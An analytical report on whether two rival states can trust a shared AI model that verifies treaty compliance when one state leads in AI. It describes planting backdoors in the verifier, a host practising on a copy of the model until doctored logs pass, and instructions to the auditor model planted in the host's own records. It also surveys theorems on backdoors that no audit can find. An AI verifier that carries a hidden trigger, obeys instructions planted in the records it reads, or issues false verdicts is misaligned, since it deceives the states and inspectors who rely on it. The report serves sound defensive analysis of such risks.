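# Trust in a shared AI treaty verifier when one state is far ahead in AI

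## What a shared AI verifier is and what each state must be able to check

A shared verifier is an AI model that two rival states both rely on to judge whether each is keeping an agreement. It reads records that neither state would show the other and gives only a short verdict. No states have announced such an arrangement, but researchers have proposed several forms of it since 2024 and tested two prototypes on harmless material. Every version requires its users to trust the model. This is harder when one state is far ahead in AI, because the leading state may be able to hide behaviour in a model where its rival cannot find it.

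States need a shared verifier because they have secrets to protect. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes a tradeoff between transparency and security, in which the openness that would prove a state's compliance may also make that state less safe. In any inspection, the host is the state whose facilities or records are examined, and the inspector is the state that relies on the result. Many agreements put each state in both roles. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after about five years of serious effort.

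Suppose that state A, which is ahead in AI, and state B, which is behind, agree not to train models to break into other countries' computer networks. Each state keeps logs of what its data centres do, including the code, the training data and the engineers' notes, and a rival could learn a great deal from them. So the same model reads A's logs inside A's facility and B's logs inside B's, and outputs "compliant" or "not compliant" each time.

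Checking that the logs are complete and genuine is a separate problem, because even an honest verifier's verdict is worthless if the logs were doctored. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses ways to test declared work, such as re-running part of it in a data centre that both sides trust.

### Information barriers and the two checks

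Nuclear arms control faced this problem first. A treaty may require a state to show that a sealed container holds a real warhead, but the radiation measurements that would prove it can also reveal the warhead's design. The usual remedy is an information barrier, which *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) defines as technology and procedures that keep the host's classified information from the inspector while still allowing an accurate assessment of what the host declared. In a typical design, the equipment compares a secret reading with an agreed threshold and shows the inspector only whether the reading passed.

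MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) point out in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* that a barrier that is good at protecting the host's secrets is just as good at withholding anything that would confirm the host's declaration. The inspector sees only a light on a box and must decide whether to trust the box.

Arms controllers distinguish between two checks on verification equipment. *Authentication* is the inspector's check that the equipment works as agreed and reports the true state of the inspected item. *Certification* is the host's check that the equipment will not leak secrets or endanger the facility. In *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, Brotz reduces both to the requirement that the equipment have the agreed functionality and no additional functionality. The second part of this requirement is the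 difficult one because it requires proving that something is absent.

A and B have four checks to make between them, because each state is host once and inspector once. If A built the model, A's two checks are easy because A knows what it put in. B has to examine the model to find out whether it would hide A's violations and whether it would leak B's secrets.

The two parties' checks conflict. MacArthur and colleagues observe that both want to be the last to inspect the equipment in private, and only one can be. A device that has spent a week in the inspector's laboratory may contain a transmitter, and one that has spent a night in the host's vault may contain a circuit that always reports a pass. The inspector also cannot take the device home after use, because it has measured something secret.

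MacArthur and colleagues propose random selection as a way round this. The host certifies several identical copies. The inspector then picks one to use in the inspection and takes another to dismantle, so a host that tampers with some of the copies risks having a tampered one taken apart. Both sides also forbid "black boxes", parts of the design that one party does not fully understand.

Random selection works well against tampering with individual copies, but much less well against a flaw that every copy shares and the laboratory fails to recognise. Tolk describes the worst case, a "hidden switch" that makes equipment perform correctly during testing but give altered results in real use, and warns that performance testing will not detect it.

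The host also gets more confidence than the inspector. It insists on total confidence in certification, while the inspector settles for "appropriate" confidence in authentication. MacArthur and colleagues think two things limit this imbalance. Inspections are usually reciprocal, so today's host is a future inspector, and either party can veto the equipment. They also assume both parties are committed to the agreement. Reciprocity is a weaker limit between A and B, because it deters a host that fears the same treatment in return, and B may be unable to return it.

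### Why use a model at all

A numerical threshold works for a mass of plutonium and for some AI rules, such as a cap on the computing power used in one training run. The rule between A and B has no such threshold. Code that trains a model to repair security flaws can look much like code that trains one to exploit them, and telling the two apart requires reading the data, notes and tests to work out what the run was for.

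Cryptography can do part of the job. An article in Lawfare describes what it could offer a treaty between the United States and China. One side runs agreed code on its private data, and the other can be certain that the right code ran on the right data. But somebody has to write that code, and some claims are hard to express precisely enough. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, needs the statement in exact mathematical form. A claim such as "this codebase contains no hardcoded secrets" is hard to put in that form, a problem that Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, calls a "semantic gap".

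One could instead run a language model under encryption, so that it never handles readable data, but this is extremely slow. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites a speed of about five minutes per token (a word or piece of a word) for a model with seven billion parameters. At that rate, a 500-token answer takes about 42 hours.

Arms control has long used human inspectors, who can judge purpose but also remember what they read. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) prefer an AI inspector because a person who examines a rival's code may learn or leak its secrets without meaning to. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers compliance tests by humans or by AI agents, and rates confidentiality as harder to protect with humans. If the inspector is an AI model, the host can erase its working memory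 after each inspection and filter every word it outputs.

### Weights, backdoors and access

The guarantee in the Lawfare article is that the right code ran. If the code is two hundred lines long and both sides have read it, that is nearly enough for them to know what the verifier will do. It is much less adequate for a model, whose behaviour comes from its *weights*, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the outputs are good. Nobody writes the weights by hand, and looking at them does not show what the model will do in the way that reading a short program does. Tolk's basic principles for treaty equipment are that inspectors can examine all source code and that the system is simple and modular. A large model lacks most of these properties.

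Brotz, writing about circuit boards and firmware, separates two kinds of software check that also apply to AI models. In an exact comparison, the inspector matches the installed software against a copy it already trusts, either bit by bit or by comparing short digests called hashes. In a functional comparison, the inspector has no trusted copy yet and must establish that the software does everything on the agreed list and nothing else. Brotz describes tools for functional comparison as a research need, and in many cases as non-existent. Exact comparison is easy for a model because its weights are a file and any file can be hashed, but B would struggle with functional comparison.

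A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour deliberately planted in a model that appears only on inputs the planter can recognise or produce. It is the machine-learning counterpart of Tolk's hidden switch. A might train the model to output "compliant" whenever a log contains a certain odd sequence of job names, which A could easily include because it writes its own logs. Another backdoor could work against B as host by making the model output "not compliant" if a particular technique appears in B's logs. A would learn one fact per inspection, but B would be falsely accused whenever the technique appeared. Random selection would not help against either backdoor, because every copy of the weights would carry it. Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors are undetectable by any feasible audit.

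How much an auditor can do depends partly on its access. An auditor with *black-box access* can only send the model inputs and look at the outputs. *White-box access* also lets it examine the weights and the internal calculations. B would want white-box access for authentication, but the weights of a strong model are themselves a valuable secret, so A would see that access as a leak. Radiation detectors raised this conflict to a lesser degree.

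A could avoid that by choosing a model whose weights are already public. But Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) note in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* that adversaries can use open models to work out deceptive inputs offline. Either host could keep revising its logs and testing them on an exact copy of the verifier until they passed.

### The proposals and what they take on trust

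In the earliest of the proposals for states, which is brief, Scher and Thiergart suggest that countries jointly build an "evaluations bot", a mutually trusted AI system that would work through sensitive data and output only a non-sensitive result. In November 2024 they estimated that it was one to four years away. They made it conditional on the system being competent, trustworthy and robust to adversaries, and warned that a model capable enough for a task might still not be trustworthy. Building the system jointly is supposed to make it trusted, but they do not work out what happens if one builder is much more skilled than the other.

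Hendrycks and colleagues come closer to the single-bit verdict in the A and B example. They picture AI systems that analyse code and commands on site and issue either a confidentiality-preserving report or a simple compliance verdict, perhaps revealing only whether a facility is creating destabilising new models. They call the idea speculative but increasingly plausible. They give it one paragraph in a long strategy paper and don't specify who would build these systems or how a rival would examine them.

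Shumailov and colleagues, at Google and Google DeepMind, argue that a capable model can act as a trusted third party for parties who distrust each other. The parties agree on a model, a prompt, limits on the inputs and a list of permitted outputs. The model must keep no memory between uses. One of their examples is close to a treaty inspection. A regulator wants to know whether a company mishandles personal data, and the company wants to protect its business secrets, so a model with access to the code and database may answer only "YES" or "NO". As a thought experiment, they imagine building the model as a physical device, which the parties could X-ray and compare with its blueprints, then place in a shielded cage.

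Shumailov and colleagues assume that somebody has already vetted the model and found it free of known vulnerabilities and backdoors. They acknowledge that the resulting guarantees are heuristic and weaker than those of cryptography. They also doubted that models of the time were good enough, because Gemini 1.5 Flash was right only 35 percent of the time when it checked whether the colouring of a small graph obeyed a simple rule. Models have since improved enormously, so that figure is now of historical interest. But better models still need vetting, and B's whole problem is that it cannot take that vetting for granted.

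Rowstron's *Agentic Witnessing* puts the idea into working software. An auditor model examines the host's files and answers questions from the inspector, and a fixed filter blocks everything except four permitted answers: true, false, unsure and error. The limit on leakage is simple arithmetic. One answer out of four carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and the inspector may ask about 40 questions, so a session can reveal at most

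40 × 2 = 80 bits.

An 80-bit cap would prevent anyone from extracting a 256-bit encryption key in a single session. But four sessions could carry 320 bits, so a treaty with regular inspections would also need to cap the total across sessions.

Rowstron tested the system on 21 published computer science projects, treating the code as private. When asked whether the code implemented the accompanying paper, the system answered yes for 18 projects and gave partial or negative answers for three, which seemed correct on human inspection. When Rowstron swapped in the wrong paper, it answered no all 21 times. Both runs also included three questions about the code alone: whether it was complete and tested, how polished it was, and whether its cryptography was correct. Although the code was the same in both runs, 18 of these 63 answers changed. Rowstron regards these as borderline cases, but a state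 accused on the basis of one such answer might be more concerned.

Users of this system must trust the auditor model and the secure hardware around it, called a trusted execution environment. This is a sealed area of a computer that outside software cannot read and that can sign a statement identifying the program running inside. Rowstron only emulated this hardware. The tests also used a remote commercial model, so the model's provider would have seen parts of the files.

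A dishonest host can also plant instructions to the auditor in its own records. Rowstron accepts that this may succeed and relies on a signed transcript as evidence afterwards. The full transcript is encrypted so that only the host can open it. That may be enough between companies, where a court can order disclosure, but rival states have no such court.

Duddu and He built what they describe as the first full implementation of the concept Shumailov and colleagues had sketched. In September 2026 they reported tests on real secure hardware from Intel and Nvidia. They trained models of seven to nine billion parameters to resist attempts to extract private inputs, and added a second model that checks each output and rewrites any that reveal private information. Under hostile questioning, the unprotected models leaked private details in roughly half to all of their answers, depending on the model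 and task. With both protections, the average fell to 4 percent or less. These figures count only details that an automatic detector marked as sensitive, so true leakage may be higher. The results are relevant to certification, which is the host's concern.

For authentication, the system provides signed hashes that show which weights ran, on which inputs, and with what output. This performs Brotz's exact comparison well. It assures B that the model in A's facility is the same one B examined beforehand, but the hash will still match if B's examination missed a backdoor.

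All parties must also trust the chip makers, and the tests do not cover attacks that infer secrets from timing or power use. A party's *trusted computing base* is the hardware and software it must trust for its own check to be meaningful. A and B share one in this design, but *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* outlines a way to monitor computation without mutually trusted chips.

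## Which capability gaps matter and how large they are

A state can be ahead in AI in several ways, and each threatens a shared verifier differently. The most visible lead is in building models, which matters because the state with weaker models (B) may be unable to supply a verifier that understands the research of the leading state (A). But even if B were far behind, it could safely rely on one of A's models if it could examine that model well enough.

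If state A is far ahead in AI, whether state B can trust a shared verifier depends on how good B is at finding hidden behaviour compared with how good A is at planting it. Either skill may lag behind general progress in AI. A laboratory may train excellent models but have little practice searching them for sabotage.

Finding a backdoor is also much harder than confirming one. If a defector told B which sequence of job names set off A's backdoor, B could enter it and watch the verdict change. Green (2026), in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, describes something similar in cryptography. When an attack recovers secret keys, anyone given the code can check that it works. Subtler results may need experts to confirm them. So a state that is behind can often use a discovery it could not have made, if somebody shares it.

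A may also be better at making records that fool a verifier with no backdoor. A may know of flaws in the cryptography or hardware the verifier relies on, which could let A forge results without altering the model.

B has to guess how large these leads are. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had unusually deep access to the US developer Anthropic when it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. A rival state would have only the redacted version unless it learned more through espionage.

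A cannot easily reassure B either, because it can demonstrate a skill it has but cannot demonstrate that it lacks one. B may therefore reject an honest verifier.

### Who built the verifier and who is inspected

The effect of these gaps depends on which state built the model and which is the host. The four cases below follow from the definitions of authentication and certification, not from any published study.

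| Builder | Host | Hardest check | Who must make it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (stronger) | A | Authentication: would a backdoor hide A's violations? | B | False "compliant" |
| A | B (weaker) | Certification: would the model leak B's secrets or harm B? | B | Leak or false accusation |
| B | A | Authentication: could A's records fool the model? | B | False "compliant" |
| B | B | Authentication: would a backdoor hide B's violations? | A | False "compliant" |

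If one model inspects both states, two of these cases apply at once, because the state that built it is the host in one inspection and the inspector in the other.

In the first case, A built the model that now inspects A, so B has to authenticate the work of a more skilled rival. If B misses a backdoor, it gets a false "compliant" verdict and no sign that anything is wrong.

When the same model inspects B, the hard check for B is certification. But B has a simple defence against leaks that doesn't require understanding the model. It can run the model on its own shielded hardware and write a short filter that lets out only "compliant" or "not compliant", which limits the verdict to one bit per inspection. B can therefore control leaks much better than false verdicts, even if it is poor at finding backdoors.

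The filter does not ensure that that one bit is correct. If a backdoor makes the model accuse B falsely, B may be able to disprove the accusation only by opening its records to A, which would leak information in another way. As inspector, A mainly has to make sure that B has not swapped the weights or doctored the logs.

If B builds the model, it no longer has to search for A's backdoors, unless it adapted one of A's public models or trained on text that A had tampered with. Either could introduce a backdoor. A is well placed to certify B's model before letting it read A's secrets. However, A hosts the model and chooses what it reads, which is a problem for B.

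The hardest check falls on A only when B both builds and hosts the verifier. A's better auditors help but may not be enough, because some backdoors cannot be detected by any feasible audit. A's lead does not protect it if B knows how to plant one of these backdoors.

### How a stronger host can fool an honest verifier

Even if B builds a verifier with no backdoor and A's facility runs exactly the model B supplied, A can still obtain a false verdict by practising on a copy of the model. Shumailov and colleagues raised this problem for models with public weights, but it also arises for private ones. A will want to examine the model before using it on secret records, and it can practise on the copy it receives for certification.

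A simple calculation shows how much practice can help. Suppose the verifier catches a forbidden training run 999 times out of 1,000, and its rare mistakes depend on details that A can vary, such as the wording of the engineers' notes. If each version of the records has an independent 0.1 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of *n* versions passes is

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of fooling the verifier and attempts are independent, A has a 63 percent chance of at least one success after 1,000 attempts and more than 99 percent after 5,000. A then submits the version that passed, and B never learns about the failures. Real attempts would not be independent, because a skilled attacker would learn from each failure. But the verifier's 99.9 percent accuracy in ordinary tests is a poor guide to how it would perform against a host that can practice against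 it first.

A could hide a forbidden project without falsifying its records. It could divide the project into parts that each look like ordinary security research, and use its better models to write a coherent, innocent explanation for every part. Or A's methods may be so new that B's model cannot tell what they are for. In both cases, A's lead in building models directly makes violations harder for the inspector to detect.

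B could try to keep the weights secret from A, perhaps by sealing them in special hardware. A would then have to run a rival's "black box" next to its most sensitive files, which MacArthur and colleagues' rule for nuclear equipment forbids. The filter on the verdict might make A more willing to accept this, but A could still practise on similar models of its own.

Alternatively, B could require A to submit hashes of its records before A receives the model. Any later change to those records would then be detectable. This protects the first inspection, but A will have time to write new records with access to the model before the second, so B would need to supply a sufficiently different verifier each time.

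### How far apart are the United States and China?

The United States leads China on public measures as of late 2026, but the size of the lead depends heavily on what the tests cover. Many of these measures compare closed models, which customers can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best US models are closed and the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the comparison is a rough guide to the gap between the two countries.

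*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on a common scale. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open-weight models with a score of 337, against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. An earlier Anthropic model had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The strongest US open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, so China leads the United States in open-weight models on this measure.

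The 93-day figure depends on when the lag is measured. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it has grown by a day every day since. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Moonshot unveiled the model on 23 October. Measured to that date, the lag was about 52 days.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, found a larger gap. It tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI tested a different model on different tasks, so comparing its figure with the three-month estimate doesn't show that the gap shrank during the year. Chinese officials might also discount a figure from the US government.

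Cybersecurity is the measured skill closest to attacking the systems around a verifier, and Chinese models do worse there than on the general index. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) included a test of whether models could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top US models averaged 76.2 percent.

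Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did much better. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute reported in December that the model had roughly matched an Anthropic model from June on three simulated networks. The institute thinks the lag in cyber skills is still roughly the four to seven months it estimated in July. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written by Barry for the research group Epoch AI, gives a similar figure, and the leading open-weight model in that analysis was also Chinese.

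All these figures are for models that developers have released or announced. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. US companies have stronger private models, and Chinese companies may too, so the true gap could be wider or narrower than the public one. None of these tests measures how well models can plant or find backdoors.

### What a lag of six months means

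For at least some tasks, a lag in months can be converted into a difference in ability. METR measures models by their *time horizon*, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

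Suppose B's models follow the same curve as A's, six months later. The ratio between their time horizons is then

2^(6 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 3.2.

If B's best model can do tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, A's can do tasks that take about 25.

The result changes a good deal with the inputs. Raschka's lag of 93 days gives a factor of 1.8, and CAISI's eight months gives 4.7. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated from METR's data that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones, and calculated a factor of 1.74, which fits its longer doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same lag gives a factor of 2.3. So when progress speeds up, B can fall further behind in ability even if its lag in months stays the same.

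None of this measures skill at auditing. Kwa and colleagues based the time horizon on software and machine-learning tasks, where a tester can check whether the model succeeded. An auditor who finds no backdoor can't tell whether there was none or the audit missed it. The 50 percent success rate used to define the time horizon is also far too low for auditing, because a single missed backdoor can make every verdict worthless.

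METR's tests of judgement are a little closer to an auditor's work, and models do much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. An auditor looking for an unknown backdoor also has to invent tests. If AI adds little to that work, human expertise may matter more than either state's best model, and the factor of 3.2 would overstate A's advantage.

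The gap in time horizons could also understate A's advantage. A small lead in planting backdoors would be decisive if it let A plant ones that B's auditors couldn't find. Nobody knows how to convert time horizons into a probability of finding a backdoor. Experiments in which one team plants hidden behaviour and another searches for it are more informative, and they show that the searchers' access and tools also matter.

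### Flaws in the cryptography beneath the verifier

B could examine a model perfectly and still be deceived about which model ran. Duddu and He's design uses hashes to identify the weights and digital signatures to show that the secure hardware produced the result. Both depend on mathematical problems that are supposed to be too hard for anyone to solve.

A flaw in the hash function would help A most if A had built the model. A could then prepare two sets of weights with the same hash, one sound and one rigged, and give B the sound set to examine. For an ideal 256-bit hash, finding such a pair takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts. If B had built the model, A would have to match the hash of a file it had not chosen, which takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. Neither is feasible by brute force, so A would need a mathematical shortcut. A shortcut for forging signatures would be even more useful, because A could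 produce a valid-looking record of an inspection that never took place.

AI is now finding shortcuts of this general kind. In July 2026, Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which described attacks on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

The next discoveries did concern cryptography in use, and outsiders learned much less about them. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not disclose which algorithms were affected, how they found the weaknesses, or exactly when. They said the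 weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers.

The first official public notice came three days earlier, on 2 December, when the US cybersecurity agencies ONCD, NSA, and CISA said that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in use. The NSA also urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to move to post-quantum methods faster (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). According to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026, *The world is not ending*), that week's mixed messages left even cybersecurity experts struggling to judge how serious the threat was.

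If a shared verifier had already been running on the affected cryptography, the US government would have known about a weakness in the inspection system for some unknown period while its treaty partner did not. The announcement does not show that the weaknesses would have allowed anyone to forge a verdict, but the partner could not have ruled this out or found out how long the US had known.

B has some reasons to be less alarmed. The United States relies on the same cryptography, so it has a strong reason to replace it. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that laboratories outside the United States also do research, so others may find the same flaws. The advice to adopt post-quantum standards also suggests that the problem lies more in signatures and public-key encryption than in hashes, since those standards replace the first two but still use hashes. This is an inference, because the companies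 have not named the algorithms.

B could insist on post-quantum signatures and two different hash functions, so that one discovery would not defeat the whole system. It could also compare the weights bit by bit with its own copy, as Brotz describes, which would remove the need for a hash in that step. But B would need a trustworthy way to read the weights inside A's facility, and A may know of flaws in the hardware too.

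### The two governments' evaluators

B needs its own experts because it cannot just take A's word for an audit. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) finds an "expertise-authority gap" in both the United States and China. The people who know how to test advanced models usually have little power, and the agencies in charge often lack that expertise.

The United States nevertheless has more official experience testing AI models. CAISI has agreements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. The National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. Under an executive order of June 2026, national security agencies are developing classified tests of models' advanced cyber skills, and developers may give the agencies up to 30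 days of access before releasing a model.

These arrangements are voluntary, and politics has disrupted them. In April 2026, the White House removed CAISI's new director after four days in the job. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to pause publishing its evaluations, although its joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out in July.

China's closest counterpart to CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutions. The network does not test models itself, but several of its members do, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory is among the institutions building up this ability. Asia Society sees no sign that Chinese testers work as closely with developers as CAISI does or have similar arrangements for classified tests, though secret work by China's security services would be hard to see from outside. China's internet regulator requires developers of large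 language models to undergo security assessments, which CAISI has no legal power to do.

If China were the weaker state in a verification agreement, its evaluators would therefore start with less experience of the strongest models. But neither country's experience quite fits the task, because their evaluators mostly test whether a model could help someone attack a network or build a weapon. Authenticating a verifier means searching for something its builder has hidden, and it probably requires much deeper access.

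Access to the AI system under test already causes friction. Chinese researchers have argued that a meaningful safety assessment requires such access, and Asia Society warns that officials in Washington can easily interpret this argument as pressure to hand over sensitive American technology.

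## What has been proved about backdoors that no audit can find

Cryptographers have proved that, in some models, a builder can hide a backdoor that no auditor with realistic computing power could find, however skilled. If such a proof applied to a shared verifier, B could not protect itself by catching up with A in auditing. But each proof covers only certain models and certain kinds of access.

### What "undetectable" means

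Cryptographers define undetectability through a guessing game. A referee secretly flips a coin and gives the auditor either an honestly trained model or a backdoored one. The auditor examines it and answers "honest" or "backdoored". The auditor's *advantage* measures how well its answers track the truth:

advantage = | Pr("backdoored", given a backdoored model) − Pr("backdoored", given an honest model) |.

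An auditor with no advantage is right 50 percent of the time, and one with an advantage of 0.01 is right 50.5 percent of the time. The two kinds of model are *computationally indistinguishable* if every efficient auditor has a negligible advantage.

The exact meanings of "efficient" and "negligible" here depend on a security parameter *n*, such as the length of a secret key, which the builder can increase. An auditor is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. An advantage is negligible if, as *n* grows, it eventually falls below 1/*n*, 1/*n*² and 1 over every other fixed power of *n*.

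Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to machine learning in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They call a backdoor undetectable if the backdoored model is computationally indistinguishable from one that a particular honest training procedure would produce. A backdoor is *black-box undetectable* if this holds for auditors who can only query the model, and *white-box undetectable* if it holds even for auditors who have a complete description of the model, including every weight. White-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee because an auditor with the weights can run every test that an auditor without them can (*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, 2026).

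Under either definition, a backdoored model must be as accurate on ordinary inputs as one without a backdoor, because otherwise a simple accuracy test could distinguish them. B therefore cannot infer from a verifier's excellent test results whether it contains a backdoor of this kind.

### The 2022 theorems

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist, then for any training procedure, a builder can produce a model with a black-box undetectable backdoor. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. The proof ties the backdoor to a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce.

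B has almost no chance of finding the backdoor by testing if setting it off requires a secret as hard to guess as 128 random bits. Even if B made a billion guesses a second for a billion years, it would try only about 3 × 10²⁵ of the 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possibilities, and its chance of success would be about one in ten trillion.

White-box access helps B only partly against this backdoor. B might notice that the model contains a mechanism for checking signatures, which a verifier without a backdoor would not need, and this would give B good grounds to reject the model. But B still could not find an input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree, so it could never demonstrate a false verdict.

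The backdoor is also *non-replicable*, meaning that seeing examples of inputs that trigger it does not help anyone make new ones. If a defector gave B one of A's doctored logs, B could confirm that the backdoor existed but could not use it. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) built a version for image classifiers that worked but needed considerable extra computation.

The white-box theorems are much narrower. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove them for two kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer between input and output:

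- For *random Fourier feature* networks, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. Post-quantum cryptography relies on the same family of problems.
- For *random ReLU* networks, named after a simple function that each unit applies, the proof assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern hidden in random data.

In both cases, the first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the known distribution of these numbers gives an auditor a natural baseline. A language model has many layers, and long training produces weights whose distribution nobody can describe as simply. The white-box theorems therefore do not cover the kind of model that A and B would use.

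These white-box backdoors also have a weakness. Anyone who sees one input before and after the builder alters it can work out how to alter others. This would help B little, because B never sees A's records.

Even if A proved to B that it had followed an agreed training procedure on agreed data, its model could still contain a backdoor. In the white-box constructions, the builder does exactly that and tampers only with the random numbers. Revealing those numbers afterwards does not expose the backdoor, because they still look random. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the auditor could supply the random numbers, that the builder could prove it drew them properly, or that several parties could generate them together. They add that these measures work only when the builder contributes nothing beyond computing power. Checking a builder who also contributes expertise is much harder, and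 A's expertise may be the reason B wants A's model.

B might instead train the finished model a little more, hoping to disrupt any hidden backdoor. But the 2022 paper shows that a builder can convert any neural network into one of similar size that gives identical outputs and that standard training leaves unchanged. B would probably notice that its training had no effect, and could treat that as a warning.

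### Larger networks and language models

Later work extends the white-box results to larger models, but always with conditions. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to the case of a treaty verifier. Its theorem covers deep networks and language models, but only if the honest builder would also have obfuscated the model before releasing it, meaning scrambled it so that it behaves as before but nobody can understand how it works.

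The theorem requires *indistinguishability obfuscation*, a particularly strong method of disguising how a program works. If two programs behave identically, nobody can efficiently tell which one an obfuscated version came from. For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues also assume a way to hide a secret code in ordinary-looking text. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and indistinguishability obfuscation is still far too slow for practical use.

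B could avoid the theorem by refusing any obfuscated model. MacArthur and colleagues' rule against "black boxes" in nuclear verification equipment would have the same effect. But A has a legitimate reason to want obfuscation, which would let B hold a copy of the verifier without learning the valuable methods inside it. B would lose most of the benefit of having the weights, even though the arrangement might look like a fair compromise between A's secrecy and B's white-box access.

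Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, need no obfuscation, and their guarantee holds even against auditors with unlimited computing power. It covers deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, turning *n* numbers into a much smaller number *m*.
- In the remaining layers, small changes to the input cannot cause very large changes to the output, and vice versa.
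- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range.

Any auditor's advantage is then at most about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If the first layer compresses its input 10,000-fold, the bound is about 0.01, so even an auditor with unlimited computing power would do little better than flip a coin.

This is possible because honest models of this type already contain the same weakness. All have pairs of very different inputs that produce almost the same output, but nobody can find such a pair in a reasonable time. The dishonest builder chooses the random matrix so that the builder knows one secret change that produces a matching partner for any input. An auditor with unlimited computing power could find matching pairs by trying every possibility, but would find them in honest models too.

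The result would be hard to use against a treaty. Language models do not normally meet the theorem's conditions, because training adjusts all their layers, including the first. A would also want a log of a forbidden project to match the log of an innocent one. The theorem gives A a fixed change that it can add to any input, but does not guarantee that the changed input would be a meaningful log or would describe the forbidden project.

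Bogdanov and colleagues also report a flaw in the 2022 lattice-based backdoor that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them. The backdoor is undetectable, but it gives its builder no special power, because someone without the secret key can efficiently find more effective ways to manipulate the model than the key provides.

Researchers have made progress on more realistic image classifiers. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* applies the hidden-pattern approach to pre-trained classifiers with many layers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also covers modern classifiers, but it shows that the backdoors survived several known defences, which is weaker than a proof that they would survive all of them.

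The same paper discusses earlier backdoors designed for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. No efficient auditor can set off these backdoors, even with access to the weights. However, they are not fully white-box undetectable, so an auditor might still recognise that something is wrong.

For an ordinary, unobfuscated language model, nobody has proved either that a builder can hide a backdoor from an auditor who has the weights or that the auditor can find one.

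### Catching the trigger when it is used

An auditor who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to tell when somebody uses it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker chooses an original model and a distribution of ordinary inputs. A referee draws one input at random to be the trigger. The attacker then builds a second model that gives the wrong answer on the trigger and differs from the original on at most a small fraction ε of ordinary inputs. The defender receives either the original model with a random input or the backdoored model with the trigger, and has to say which.

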